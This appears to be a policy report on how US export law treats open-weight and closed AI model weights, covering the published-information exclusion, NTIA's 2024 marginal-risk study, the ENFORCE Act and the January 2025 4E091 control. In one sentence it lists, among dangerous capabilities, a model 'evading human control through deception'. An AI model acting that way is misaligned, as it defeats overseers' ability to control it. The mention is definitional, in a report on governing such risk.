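# How United States AI export controls treat open-weight models

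## How export law treats software, technology and published information

Export controls require government permission before certain goods, software or know-how leave the country or reach particular foreigners. The United States has long applied them to weapons and to civilian technology with military uses. In January 2025 the Commerce Department extended them to the contents of AI models for the first time. A client note from the law firm Covington, *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025), describes the new license requirement as one for "non-public model weights" of certain advanced models. The requirement did not cover models that anyone could download. This follows a much older distinction in export law between information that its holder keeps private and information that is already public.

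### Model weights, open and closed

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which are stored in one or more files. Training adjusts the weights through an enormous number of calculations until the model gives useful output. Anyone with the files, some accompanying code and adequate hardware can run the model or alter it. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of new examples, costs a tiny fraction as much as the original training and can remove the refusals that the developer built in.

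The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the file and usually sells hosted access, which lets customers send requests over the internet to the provider's computers and receive the output. The provider can log or block requests, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model puts the file where anyone may download it. It may still keep back the training data and training code, so "open-weight" implies less openness than "open source" does in ordinary software. The developer can take down the original file but cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded. It also cannot see what users do with those copies, and users can remove the model's safeguards.

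### The statute, the agency and the list

*AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) divides the US system into three parts. The Treasury runs economic sanctions, the State Department licenses weapons exports under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), and the Commerce Department covers "dual-use" items. The U.S. Code defines a dual-use item as one that has civilian applications and also military, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction or law enforcement applications. The Commerce controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which directs the Secretary of Commerce to keep a list of controlled items and another of foreign persons and end uses of concern. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

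Each entry on the Commerce Control List has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. The first digit gives a broad category (4 for computers, 5 for telecommunications and information security), and the letter gives the type of item (A for equipment, D for software, E for technology). Encryption software is 5D002. The January 2025 entry for closed model weights was 4E091, which placed them under technology. In this law, "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use an item, in tangible or intangible form. Items that the EAR cover but the list does not name are labeled EAR99. Most of them need no license, though Cremean notes that controls on particular end users and end uses still apply.

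An exporter works through these rules in a fixed order, starting with jurisdiction. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, which is Part 734 of the EAR, covers everything in the United States, US-origin items wherever they are, and some foreign-made items. Foreign-made items are covered if they contain enough controlled US content or were made with specified US technology or equipment (the foreign direct product rules). If neither the item nor the activity falls within Part 734, the exporter has no duties under the EAR. Otherwise the exporter finds the item's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), then checks whether that classification requires a license for the destination, recipient and intended use. A license exception, which is a standing permission in the regulations for anyone who meets its conditions, may remove the need to apply.

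BIS usually announces in advance how it will judge the remaining applications. Under a presumption of approval, it grants the license unless it finds a specific reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless the applicant makes an exceptional case, so the license requirement is close to a ban. Case-by-case review starts with no presumption either way. Applications carry no fee, and Congress has said that decisions should generally come within 30 days. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) reports that a first license can take a month or more in practice, which is a long time for an AI company that tests a new model in weeks.

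### Exporting something without shipping it

For software and information, the method of transfer does not matter. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a compliance guide, lists emails, conversations, video sessions and downloads from the cloud alongside physical parcels. Part 734 sets out several separate acts:

- An export is an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States. Sending a file to a server or a colleague abroad qualifies.
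- A deemed export is the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.
- A reexport is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another, or a release abroad to a national of a third country.
- A transfer (in-country) is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country.

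Deemed exports matter to AI companies, which employ many foreign nationals. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of an American in a Manhattan office who shares prompts containing controlled biological information with a Canadian, which the law treats as an export to Canada. The deemed export rule covers technology and source code, the human-readable text of a program, but not object code, the compiled form that a machine runs. So whether BIS classifies something as technology or as compiled software determines whether the rule covers it.

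A release has to reveal something. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) explains that a foreign person's theoretical or potential access is not a release, because nothing has yet passed to them. It also explains that when someone hacks into a database and takes controlled technology, the hacker, not the unwitting victim, has caused the release. Giving someone a password while knowing that it will lead to an unauthorized release requires the same authorization as giving them the technology. Unclassified files protected by sufficiently strong end-to-end encryption can cross borders without counting as exports, as long as nobody intentionally stores them in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

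Hosted access to a model is hard to classify under these rules. BIS wrote in 2016 that the EAR do not control services as such, except under two provisions, one on help with weapons programs and one on servicing items involved in a violation. When a customer sends questions to a model on a US server, the weights stay on the server, so under the ordinary definitions they have not been exported. But Bloomfield and colleagues argue that if a public model's answers gave controlled biological information to foreign citizens, that could itself be a deemed export, for which the developer or deployer would be responsible.

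### The exclusion for published material

Section 734.3(b)(3) excludes several kinds of information and software from the EAR, the most important being those that are "published". Under section 734.7, unclassified technology or software is published when it has been "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further ...". The listed routes include open subscriptions, public libraries, unlimited distribution at a conference and posting on a publicly accessible website. Submitting a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to a journal also counts, if the author intends it to become public on acceptance.

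Publishing software removes it from the EAR's jurisdiction, which goes further than a license exception. The software's former ECCN, its destination, its recipient and any presumption of denial no longer matter. The definition of "published" also does not require government permission to publish. A company might need a license to send a program to a customer in Beijing, but once it had posted the program for everyone, it would no longer need one under the EAR.

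During the consultation that led to the 2016 rule, well before AI models were at issue, one commenter called internet posting a "loophole" because the site could be obscure and the definition set no minimum time for the posting to stay up. Another warned of intentional abuse. BIS kept the wording and confirmed that published technology and software are not subject to the EAR. At the same time, the State Department had proposed a stricter rule for weapons data, under which information released without authorization would not have counted as public. BIS received thirty comments opposing that approach and replied that its own rule contained no such provision.

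BIS said in 2016 that copyright does not count as a "restriction" under the definition, so a developer can publish model weights and still own them. Many open-weight models come with terms that forbid certain uses but let anyone copy and share the weights. These terms probably do not stop the weights from counting as published, because the definition concerns further dissemination, not use. Terms that barred redistribution could well do so. When a commenter observed that the definition did not address posting by someone other than the rightful owner, BIS agreed and left such cases to other laws. Similarly, under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the EAR did not apply when a scientist published in breach of a Department of Energy grant, though the scientist could face sanctions elsewhere.

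Before release, an intention to publish keeps material outside the EAR only in limited circumstances. One is the journal submission already described. Another is fundamental research, which covers science, engineering and mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. If a company decides to keep a result proprietary, that result becomes subject to the EAR. A developer that plans to post its weights next month but sends them to an overseas business partner now would have to fit within one of these provisions for the weights to be outside the EAR when sent.

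These rules predate the AI debate by decades. The definition of fundamental research goes back to NSDD-189, a 1985 presidential directive. The wording on published information closely matches that of the four multilateral export control groups to which the United States belongs, including the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. In 2018, Congress gave Commerce power to control "emerging and foundational" technologies but barred it from using that power on anything described in section 1702(b), a provision of an older emergency-powers law that protects personal communications and informational materials such as publications and films.

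Still, BIS can amend the definition of "published" because it is a regulation. The current text, reproduced in the eCFR's *Published*, has two exceptions. Under the first, added in 2020, certain computer files for making firearms stay controlled even after someone posts them online, if they are ready to feed into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. The second concerns encryption.

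### Encryption, the closest precedent

The Commerce Department took over export controls on commercial encryption in the mid-1990s, and the government declined to exempt encryption software that had been published. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption items* still attributes the control to the software's "functional capacity to encrypt information", not to any ideas it conveys. As an odd result, the notes to section 734.3 place a printed book of encryption source code outside the EAR, while the same code on a disk is initially subject to the EAR. Model weights are more like the disk than the book, since people want them for what they do and hardly anyone could learn much by reading them.

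Besides keeping jurisdiction over encryption, BIS has a special definition of its export, now section 734.17. The general definition requires an actual shipment or transmission, and a person who puts a file on a website has not obviously sent it to anyone. The special definition includes making software available for transfer outside the country over the internet, unless the person posting it takes adequate precautions. For some products, these include checking that the requester's address does not belong to a foreign government and making the recipient acknowledge the controls.

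By 2000 the government had largely dropped such precautions for source code that was free to all. That October the agency, then called the Bureau of Export Administration, issued a set of questions and answers, *Encryption Policy* (2000). It allowed academics to post encryption source code under a license exception if they notified the government in writing by the time of export, and they did not have to screen downloaders. Posting did not by itself establish "knowledge" of a prohibited export, even though people in embargoed countries could download the file. Emailing the same code directly to someone in Sudan still required a license, because the sender knew where it was going.

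The remaining controls on public encryption software then ended in stages. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011) removed controls on public mass-market programs in object code, and on object code whose source was already public. The bureau reasoned that no rule restricted making such software public, and that public software was by definition open to any user, so ending jurisdiction would have "no effect on export control policy". It freed public source code in 2016, subject to an email notice. Since 2021, the notice has been required only for "non-standard cryptography", which roughly means methods that no recognized standards body has adopted or published. Encryption that is not public is still controlled, with a license exception for most products and case-by-case review for the rest.

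This history shows why a rule that licenses exports does not automatically cover a public download. A license approves sending a given item to a given recipient in a given country for a stated use, but someone who posts a file publicly knows only what the item is, not who will download it, where, or for what use. To control posting, BIS would have to keep the material subject to the EAR after publication, as it does for firearm files, and treat making it available as an export, as it did for encryption. People who had written encryption software challenged that combination in court in the 1990s on free-speech grounds.

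The exclusion also covers only the published item. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption items not subject to the EAR*, a product does not become public merely because it contains public code; it is a new item that its maker has to assess as a whole. By the same logic, a company that further trains a downloaded open-weight model and keeps the result private could not rely on the original's publication to exclude the new weights from the EAR.

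## 2023 and 2024: the first official decisions on open weights

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI on October 30, 2023. The order required developers of the largest models to report to the Commerce Department, and it commissioned a study of models whose weights anyone could download. It did not add model weights to the Commerce Control List, which had no entry naming them at the time.

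### The executive order and the 10^26 figure

The reporting duty began at 10^26 training operations (additions, multiplications and similar steps). A developer that reached this threshold had to tell Commerce about its plans and hand over test results, but could still publish the weights afterwards. The order let the Secretary of Commerce change the threshold. BIS later used the same figure in 4E091, its 2025 control on closed weights.

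The study covered "dual-use foundation models", a term defined separately. These were general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of weights, or "parameters", that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model that met these criteria was covered even if it had built-in safeguards.

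The study went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce agency that advises the President on telecommunications and internet policy and has no power over exports. In February 2024, NTIA published a request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It asked how many recipients, such as 10,000 or a million, would make weights "widely available", whether anyone could regain control of weights already released, and how long an open model took to match a closed one. It also asked whether 10^26 would remain a useful threshold in the long term. NTIA received 332 comments.

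### The marginal-risk test

NTIA published its findings in July 2024 as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The analysis turned on marginal risk, the risk that open weights add to what closed models and other technologies already create. NTIA counted a risk as marginal if it met three conditions:

- It is greater for models with widely available weights than for comparable closed models.
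- It is greater for dual-use foundation models than for smaller AI models or other technology, such as search engines.
- It comes from future releases, over and above the weights already in circulation.

A model that explains how to make a poison fails the second condition if anyone can find the recipe with a search engine. A model may meet the first condition if it refuses such requests on its developer's servers but complies once users have stripped the safeguards from a downloaded copy. NTIA applied the third condition mainly to proposals for restricting weights, since a restriction cannot recall files that people already have. It added that the existence of equally unsafe systems would not make it wise to release another.

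The third condition is hard to satisfy with evidence. Most research on model capabilities uses models that developers have already released, so it provides little evidence about the next release. NTIA acknowledged that the evidence needed to justify restricting a model might arrive only after its release.

### What NTIA found in mid-2024

NTIA concluded that no model at the time, open or closed, gave more help with weapons of mass destruction than information already on the internet. It thought future models might, especially if developers trained them on confidential or carefully selected weapons-related data. An attacker would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Biological design tools, specialized models that work with DNA or proteins, raised a different concern because they could generate new information. Some had only hundreds of millions of parameters, far below the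 order's minimum.

NTIA expected that, in the near term, open models would help cyberattackers most with phishing and other ways of tricking people. Attackers already had free tools, and many might not bother to rebuild their methods around an AI model. Defenders could also use open models, without sending sensitive data to an outside company.

The argument closest to export policy concerned China and other "countries of concern". US controls on advanced chips are meant to limit these countries' computing power, but a downloadable American model gives them the result of that computing without the chips. NTIA reported that leading labs had already built models of similar ability from the architecture and training process of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. It also noted that a US developer cannot see whether a foreign military is running its model. On the other hand, open American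 models could draw other countries into a US-centered technology ecosystem and make them less likely to adopt a rival's.

OpenAI told NTIA that it had disrupted state-affiliated hackers who were using ChatGPT, which it could do partly because it hosted the model itself. NTIA observed that the hackers had used a closed model even though open ones were available. It said it was unknown how much open models add to foreign military research.

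The best-documented harm came from open image models, which people were already using to make child sexual abuse material and sexual images of real people without their consent. Those models had well under 10 billion parameters, so a restriction based on the executive order's definition would not have covered them.

NTIA also said that open weights let outside researchers audit models and study safety techniques, and that they lower costs for small companies that build AI products. It doubted that they would increase competition much among developers of the most advanced models, where computing costs dominate.

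### No restriction yet, and a plan for monitoring

NTIA considered restricting open weights, monitoring them, and leaving them alone or actively promoting them. It recommended monitoring. It wrote that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. A ban would also have cut off much of the research that could produce better evidence, and developers in other countries could have kept publishing weights.

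This left export controls as an option for later. NTIA's *Recommendations* suggested that the government might be able to restrict weights under existing statutes, "such as the Export Administration Act", but did not examine the legal authority in detail. Congress had replaced that 1979 act with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. NTIA also did not explain how export controls could cover published weights, which the EAR exclude.

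The monitoring plan used closed models as an early warning. NTIA expected open models to show similar abilities "within months or years" of the leading closed ones, so if a closed model could give a novice useful help with a weapon, the government could expect an open model to do so later. NTIA therefore wanted government or independent testers to examine closed models, particularly those ahead of the best open ones. It called the interval between the two the "policymaking runway". During this interval, the open-weight lag, the government has to test a new capability, decide whether it is dangerous and put any restriction in place before the capability appears in a model that anyone can copy.

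NTIA gave no figure for the runway and set no thresholds. It wanted specialists to keep a list of specific risks, each with measurable indicators, a level of concern for each indicator and possible responses. If an indicator crossed its threshold, the government would consider acting. Restrictions on weights would be justified only if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits.

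An appendix showed how this might work for a domestic attacker seeking a weapon. One indicator was the expertise a person would still need when using the model, from a specialized doctorate down to an average adult's knowledge. The other was how hard the materials were to get, from heavily regulated suppliers to a local store. If someone with a specialized master's degree could make the weapon with materials from a specialty supplier that faced no legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials.

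The grid lists restricting models as an option in 11 of its 16 combinations. It is the only option in two, where a hobbyist or an average adult could make the weapon even though the materials were already heavily regulated. NTIA presented the grid as an illustration and left specialists to set the actual thresholds.

The plan had practical weaknesses, some of which NTIA pointed out. The government could not yet monitor or respond to many of these risks. Simple measures of size were also quickly becoming outdated. Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a number of benchmarks. And an early warning from American closed models would help only if the government could influence whoever published the open equivalent, so NTIA stressed agreement with other countries.

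### The ENFORCE Act

Congress had begun considering a more direct approach before NTIA finished. On May 8, 2024, two Republicans and two Democrats in the House, led by Foreign Affairs Committee chairman Michael McCaul, introduced the ENFORCE Act. The committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024) explained that BIS could stop exports of advanced chips but lacked "clear legal authority" over AI systems themselves, and warned that an American company could sell its most powerful system to China without applying for a license.

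The size of this gap is debatable. *Bipartisan Group Introduces Legislation to Control Exports of AI Systems*, a note by the law firm Fenwick, pointed out that BIS could already regulate emerging technologies under the 2018 act and had done so for some specific uses. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The ENFORCE Act Secures America's AI Leadership in the Race against China* (2024) attributed the uncertainty to the difference between weights and traditional software, since weights hold a model's abilities in a long list of numbers. BIS controlled closed weights in January 2025 without the new law. The bill may have been most useful to the agency as protection in court. Reuters' *US lawmakers unveil bill to make it easier to restrict exports* (2024) described it as an attempt to "bulletproof" future AI export rules against legal challenges.

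The text as introduced, reproduced in AGORA's *ENFORCE Act* (2024), expressly included model weights in its definition of an AI system. It borrowed the executive order's examples of dangerous capabilities but dropped the minimum number of parameters. It also reached systems that could "reasonably be expected" to show such capabilities. That definition was to last until Commerce wrote its own, within a year. For covered systems, the President could then:

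- require a license for exports, reexports and in-country transfers, "including items that are not subject to control under this subchapter";
- require a license for other activities by Americans, anywhere in the world, that might support the development or use of such systems.

As an example of the second power, the committee said BIS could require leading US labs to carry out security checks before working with labs linked to the Chinese military. The first power, to license items "not subject to control", mattered more for open-weight developers. Published weights normally fall outside the EAR, but this power could, on its face, cover them.

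Another, seemingly technical clause would have amended section 1702(b), which protects informational materials and limits Commerce's power over emerging technologies. That protection has an exception for exports controlled under parts of the repealed 1979 act. The bill would have replaced that reference with one to the 2018 act, so that current controls could override the protection. SC Media, summarizing a Reuters story, reported that open-source models were difficult to regulate under existing law and that the bill sought to remove obstacles.

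The civil liberties group ACLU (2024) and three allies, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told the committee that under the bill Commerce could "effectively ban online publication" of AI systems. They doubted that the exclusion for published software would protect every release that developers call open, since some developers limit a model to research or forbid harmful uses. Their doubt was most justified for research-only releases, because the exclusion might not apply if only approved researchers may receive the files. The groups also objected that the listed dangers were only examples, leaving the scope of "covered" systems open, and raised free-speech concerns. They asked Congress to instruct BIS, in the bill or in a committee report, to ensure that the exclusion covered open AI systems.

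The software industry's objections were broader. SIIA's *Markup of H.R. 8315, the ENFORCE Act* (2024), a letter from a trade association with nearly 400 members, opposed any licensing of models for the time being and wanted Congress to let the executive order's reporting process mature first. SIIA argued that licensing would delay American releases and help foreign competitors, and that it was a poor fit for AI because models are "constantly learning and adapting". That description is overstated for open weights, which stay fixed in a downloaded file until someone trains them further, but licensing frequent new versions one by one would still be awkward.

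McCaul answered the open-source concern on May 22, when the committee approved an amended bill by 43 votes to 3. He said the bill would let BIS write controls on closed systems without "affecting open-source models" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support*, 2024). He was describing how he expected BIS to use the power, and the bill as introduced contained no exemption for published weights.

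Supporters from several policy organizations made a more detailed case that September in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Coalition Letter* (2024). They replied that BIS already exempted open-source technology and did not treat publication as an export. That was accurate for most software, but BIS could amend the exemption. The signatories also predicted that open-source systems would not be developed and specialized in ways that threatened national security. NTIA had been less confident, because anyone can specialize an open model after its release. The signatories favored distinguishing publicly available models from "certain licensed advanced open-source models", but did not answer the ACLU's question about restrictive licenses.

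AIP's legislative tracker, *Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports (ENFORCE) Act* (2024), lists no action on the bill after the committee vote.

### Commerce turns to closed models

In December 2023 Alan Estevez, the Commerce official in charge of export policy, said that BIS was looking at options for regulating exports of open-source language models. By May 2024 the plans under discussion were narrower. A Reuters story, which ran in the Daily Mirror as *U.S. eyes curbs on China's access to AI software*, cited three unnamed people who said that Commerce was considering restricting exports of closed models but not open-source ones. One source expected the targets to be China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

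Officials were considering using the executive order's computing threshold to decide which models to control. The research institute Epoch AI believed that no released model had yet reached it, though Google's Gemini Ultra was close, so the rule would have applied mostly to future models. Commerce might also choose a lower threshold and combine it with other factors, such as a model's training data or its ability to design dangerous proteins. Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called the threshold a good temporary measure until better tests of capability existed. Jamil Jaffer, a former White House and Justice Department official, wanted a control based on capabilities and intended use from the start.

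A rule covering only closed models would also affect competition between American companies. In Axios' *Inside the AI export controls debate* (2024), Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, predicted such a rule would hurt companies such as OpenAI and help open-source developers such as Meta leap ahead. He also doubted it would give the United States much advantage over China, because the government would struggle to track where the software went.

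## The January 2025 control on closed model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first control on model weights in the last week of the Biden administration. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the Diffusion Rule, appeared in the Federal Register on January 15. It was an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments. The rule formally took effect on January 13, but exporters did not have to comply until May 15, 2025, and had until January 15, 2026 to meet certain security conditions.

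Most of the rule's 41 pages concern advanced AI chips, which would need a license for every destination. Buyers based in the United States and 18 partner countries had an exception, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes faced a near-ban. Every other country received a quota through 2027, equal to roughly 50,000 high-end chips according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). Approved data-center operators had separate allowances.

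The control on weights added one entry, 4E091, to the Commerce Control List and supporting provisions elsewhere in the EAR. Two notes to the entry determined how it treated open-weight models.

### The threshold and how to count toward it

4E091 applied to the "parameters" of an AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. BIS defined a parameter as any value learned during training and used the term interchangeably with "model weights".

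BIS chose the number of training operations as a stand-in for capability because models trained with more computation generally perform better. It said it would consider better measures as they became available. It saw little point in controlling smaller models, which companies already stored around the world and foreign developers could also supply. Perkins Coie estimated that 10^26 operations was roughly double the number used to train the most advanced models of the time, so the entry would affect only future models.

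The entry's technical notes show how to count operations, using a very simple network as an example. Running one item of training data through the network takes two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backward to find how each parameter should change takes four more. Training a model with N parameters on D items of data therefore takes about 6 × N × D operations.

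For a language model, an item of data is a token, meaning a word or part of a word. A model with one trillion parameters that uses all of them for every token would fall outside the entry after training on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^25 operations. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^26 operations and bring it within the entry.

Fine-tuning and any other later training count toward the total. Collecting and sorting the training data does not count, and neither does the computing a finished model uses to answer questions, unless those answers become training data for another model.

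If more than ten percent of a model's training operations involved unpublished data generated by a single model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data to its training total. If the generating model's weights were also unpublished, the developer added the operations used to train that model too. Different versions of one model counted as a single model. If several unpublished models each passed the ten percent threshold, the developer added the training operations of only the one that had used the most.

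Suppose a company trains a closed model with 5 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of them on unpublished text from its own larger closed model. Training the larger model took 6 × 10^25 operations, and generating the text took 2 × 10^24. The smaller model's total is therefore 1.12 × 10^26, so 4E091 applies even though neither model's own training reached the threshold. If the company had generated the same text with an open-weight model, the total would have been 5.2 × 10^25 and the entry would not have applied.

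When a small model was trained on a large closed model's outputs, the large model's operations counted toward the small model's total. This made distillation a poor way to avoid the control and gave developers a reason to generate data with open-weight models.

### Who needed a license

Anyone who exported, reexported or transferred controlled weights needed a license, whatever the destination. BIS explained that weights are easy to copy and send, so a single diversion could make them impossible to recover. A terrorist group that obtained the file, for example, might permanently keep the model's full abilities.

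The regulation set a presumption of denial if the recipient or its ultimate parent was headquartered outside the United States and 18 partners: Canada, the United Kingdom, Norway, ten members of the European Union (France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland), Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. The list left out rivals, but also friendly countries such as India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland.

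Under this wording, a Paris subsidiary of a company from the United Arab Emirates faced a presumption of denial even though France was on the list. One passage in BIS's preamble, the explanation printed before the regulation, applies the presumption of denial to every application for model weights, but another gives the listed destinations a presumption of approval. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI and Controls on Advanced Computing* (2025) also describes the policy as a presumption of approval for those destinations. The regulation's paragraph on reviewing applications for weights contains only the presumption of denial for companies based outside those destinations.

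Companies based in the 19 places would seldom have needed to apply for a license, because BIS created License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), the only license exception available for 4E091. The recipient and its ultimate parent had to be based in those places, and the recipient had to be located outside Macau and the countries under US arms embargoes, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The weights also had to go to a facility that met the security conditions. For example, a British bank could have received a controlled model at a data center in London or São Paulo, but not in Shanghai. An American developer could have used the same exception to place its own weights in São Paulo.

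Because BIS classified weights as technology, giving them to a foreign national inside the United States would ordinarily have been a deemed export. The rule waived the license requirement for "permanent regular employees" of companies based in the 19 places. A Chinese citizen on the permanent staff of a San Francisco AI company could therefore have worked with its controlled weights without an individual license. The waiver did not mention visiting researchers or customers' staff.

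### Storage conditions and hosted access

BIS took the storage conditions for License Exception AIA from a longer set of data center guidelines. The conditions applied whether or not the facility had BIS approval to import chips in bulk. The building and its systems had to meet security standards based on those for the US government's most sensitive unclassified cloud data, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server rooms could not have windows, and the site needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.

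An operator also had to keep the weights on devices that no other organization used. For every interface that could give direct or indirect access to the weights, the operator had to limit the data rate to what the interface needed for its proper purpose. If someone could extract the weights at that rate within six months, the interface had to be narrow and well defined, and the operator had to review it and secure it against extraction. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes, so the stricter requirement would have begun at about 11 gigabytes a day.

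Staff with unescorted access had to pass vetting. The guidelines excluded anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence service of an embargoed country, and required further checks on people who had worked for companies based there. The operator also needed a program to detect insiders who might steal the weights.

BIS wrote that the rule imposed "no new restrictions" on access to hosted models through applications or programming interfaces, and argued that controlling the location of weights would let people around the world keep using even the most advanced models. An AI company could thus have sold a Brazilian customer unlimited use of a controlled model, but an application for a license to send that customer the weights would have faced a presumption of denial. The rule also did not stop customers in China from using the hosted model, although sanctions and other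 end-user controls still applied.

BIS's data-center guidelines let approved operators provide hosted access to AI models. BIS left open the possibility of prohibiting this later, but only if the government placed equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States.

### Published weights

Note 1 to 4E091 excluded the parameters of any model that its developer had published, as the EAR ordinarily defines "published". The exclusion had no legal effect because published technology already falls outside the EAR. But BIS could have kept jurisdiction over published weights, as it once did with encryption software, and the note made clear that it was not doing so. BIS described this as its general practice and judged that, for now, the benefits of open weights outweighed their risks.

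The exclusion had no upper limit on training compute. A developer could have trained a model with 10^27 operations, ten times the threshold, and posted the weights without applying for a license, screening downloaders or meeting any storage condition. Until it posted them, however, it would have needed a license to send them to a business partner in Brazil, unless another exclusion applied.

BIS added a separate protection at the end of its data-center guidelines, stating that nothing in them applies to or prevents "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". Approved operators had to agree to limits on where they stored controlled weights and to whom they transferred them. Without this protection, an operator that also developed open-weight models might have broken those terms by posting a model on a public website.

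If thieves had stolen a closed model and posted it online, the word "intentional" would have prevented the operator from using the clause to excuse its poor security. It is unclear whether the stolen copies would then count as published under Note 1, because the EAR's definition does not address posting by someone other than the owner.

### Models built on published weights

A company that trains an open-weight model further and keeps the result private ordinarily cannot rely on the original's publication. Note 1 extended the exclusion for published weights to such models, provided the additional training stayed within 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of a base figure, whichever was higher.

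The fixed number is 2.5 × 10^25 in the Federal Register document's control-list entry but 2 × 10^25 in its preamble. The entry is the binding regulation, so the higher number would have applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security's web page for the rule, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), stated that the Federal Register text prevailed over the copy posted earlier online, but that did not resolve the conflict within the Federal Register text.

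Law firms also disagreed about the base for the 25 percent. The entry uses the operations "defined in Note 2", an estimate of how many operations a developer would need to match the most advanced published model using the most efficient published methods. The base is neither the operations used to train the particular open-weight model that a company started from nor those used to train the finished model. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* used the operations that had gone into training the most advanced open-weight model. This is close to the entry's definition, but the two figures differ if that model's developer trained it inefficiently. Perkins Coie referred to 25 percent of "the total training 'operations'".

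In a hypothetical case, the best open-weight model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, and someone using the most efficient published methods could match it with 8 × 10^25. Two companies download the model, train it further and keep their versions private. Company A adds 2.4 × 10^25 operations, for a total of 1.14 × 10^26, and Company B adds 2.6 × 10^25, for a total of 1.16 × 10^26. Both totals are above the 4E091 threshold, so each company needs the exclusion.

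| Reading of the limit | Limit on further training | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control-list entry: 2.5 × 10^25, or 25% of the Note 2 figure | 2.5 × 10^25 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| Preamble: 2 × 10^25, or 25% of the Note 2 figure | 2 × 10^25 | Controlled | Controlled |
| ArentFox Schiff: 2.5 × 10^25, or 25% of the best open-weight model's operations | 2.5 × 10^25 | Not controlled | Controlled |
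| Perkins Coie: 2.5 × 10^25, or 25% of total operations, if "total" means the finished model's | About 2.9 × 10^25 | Not controlled | Not controlled |

Under the entry's wording, Company A could send its private version to a customer anywhere without a 4E091 license. Company B could not, but it could avoid the control by publishing its version.

The fixed number is exactly a quarter of 10^26, so the percentage would have mattered only once the Note 2 figure passed 10^26. At a Note 2 figure of 2 × 10^26, companies could have added up to 5 × 10^25 operations. The limit was also irrelevant to models whose total training stayed below the threshold. For example, a company that added 4 × 10^25 operations to an open-weight model trained with 5 × 10^25 would have exceeded the limit, but the total of 9 × 10^25 would still have been below the threshold.

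A separate 25 percent rule in the data-center guidelines let approved operators fine-tune a controlled closed model outside the listed places if this added no more than 25 percent to the model's own training operations.

### How an open model could free a closed one

Note 2 removed some closed models from the entry as well. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a better one was free to download. To apply the note, an exporter would have:

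1. identified the most advanced published model, according to "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks";
2. estimated how many operations a developer would need to train an equally capable model using the most efficient published methods;
3. compared this estimate with the operations used to train its own closed model.

If the closed model had used fewer operations than the estimate, 4E091 did not apply. ArentFox Schiff wrote that this let the threshold "float upwards" as developers published better models. The developers' nationality made no difference, so a Chinese company's open-weight release could have ended the control on an American company's closed model.

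Suppose an American company trains a closed model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and when it finishes, a developer could match the best open-weight model with 8 × 10^25 operations. The closed model exceeds both that figure and the 10^26 threshold, so its weights are controlled. The company can sell a hospital group in Brazil hosted access to the model, but if it applies to send the group the weights, BIS will presume denial.

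A year later another developer publishes a stronger model, and matching it would take 2 × 10^26 operations. The closed model was trained with fewer operations than that, so it drops out of 4E091, and the company can send the weights to Brazil without a license under that entry. It could also send them to many ordinary companies in China, subject to the remaining controls on military and other prohibited users. If the company has since trained a second closed model with 3 × 10^26 operations, that model stays controlled.

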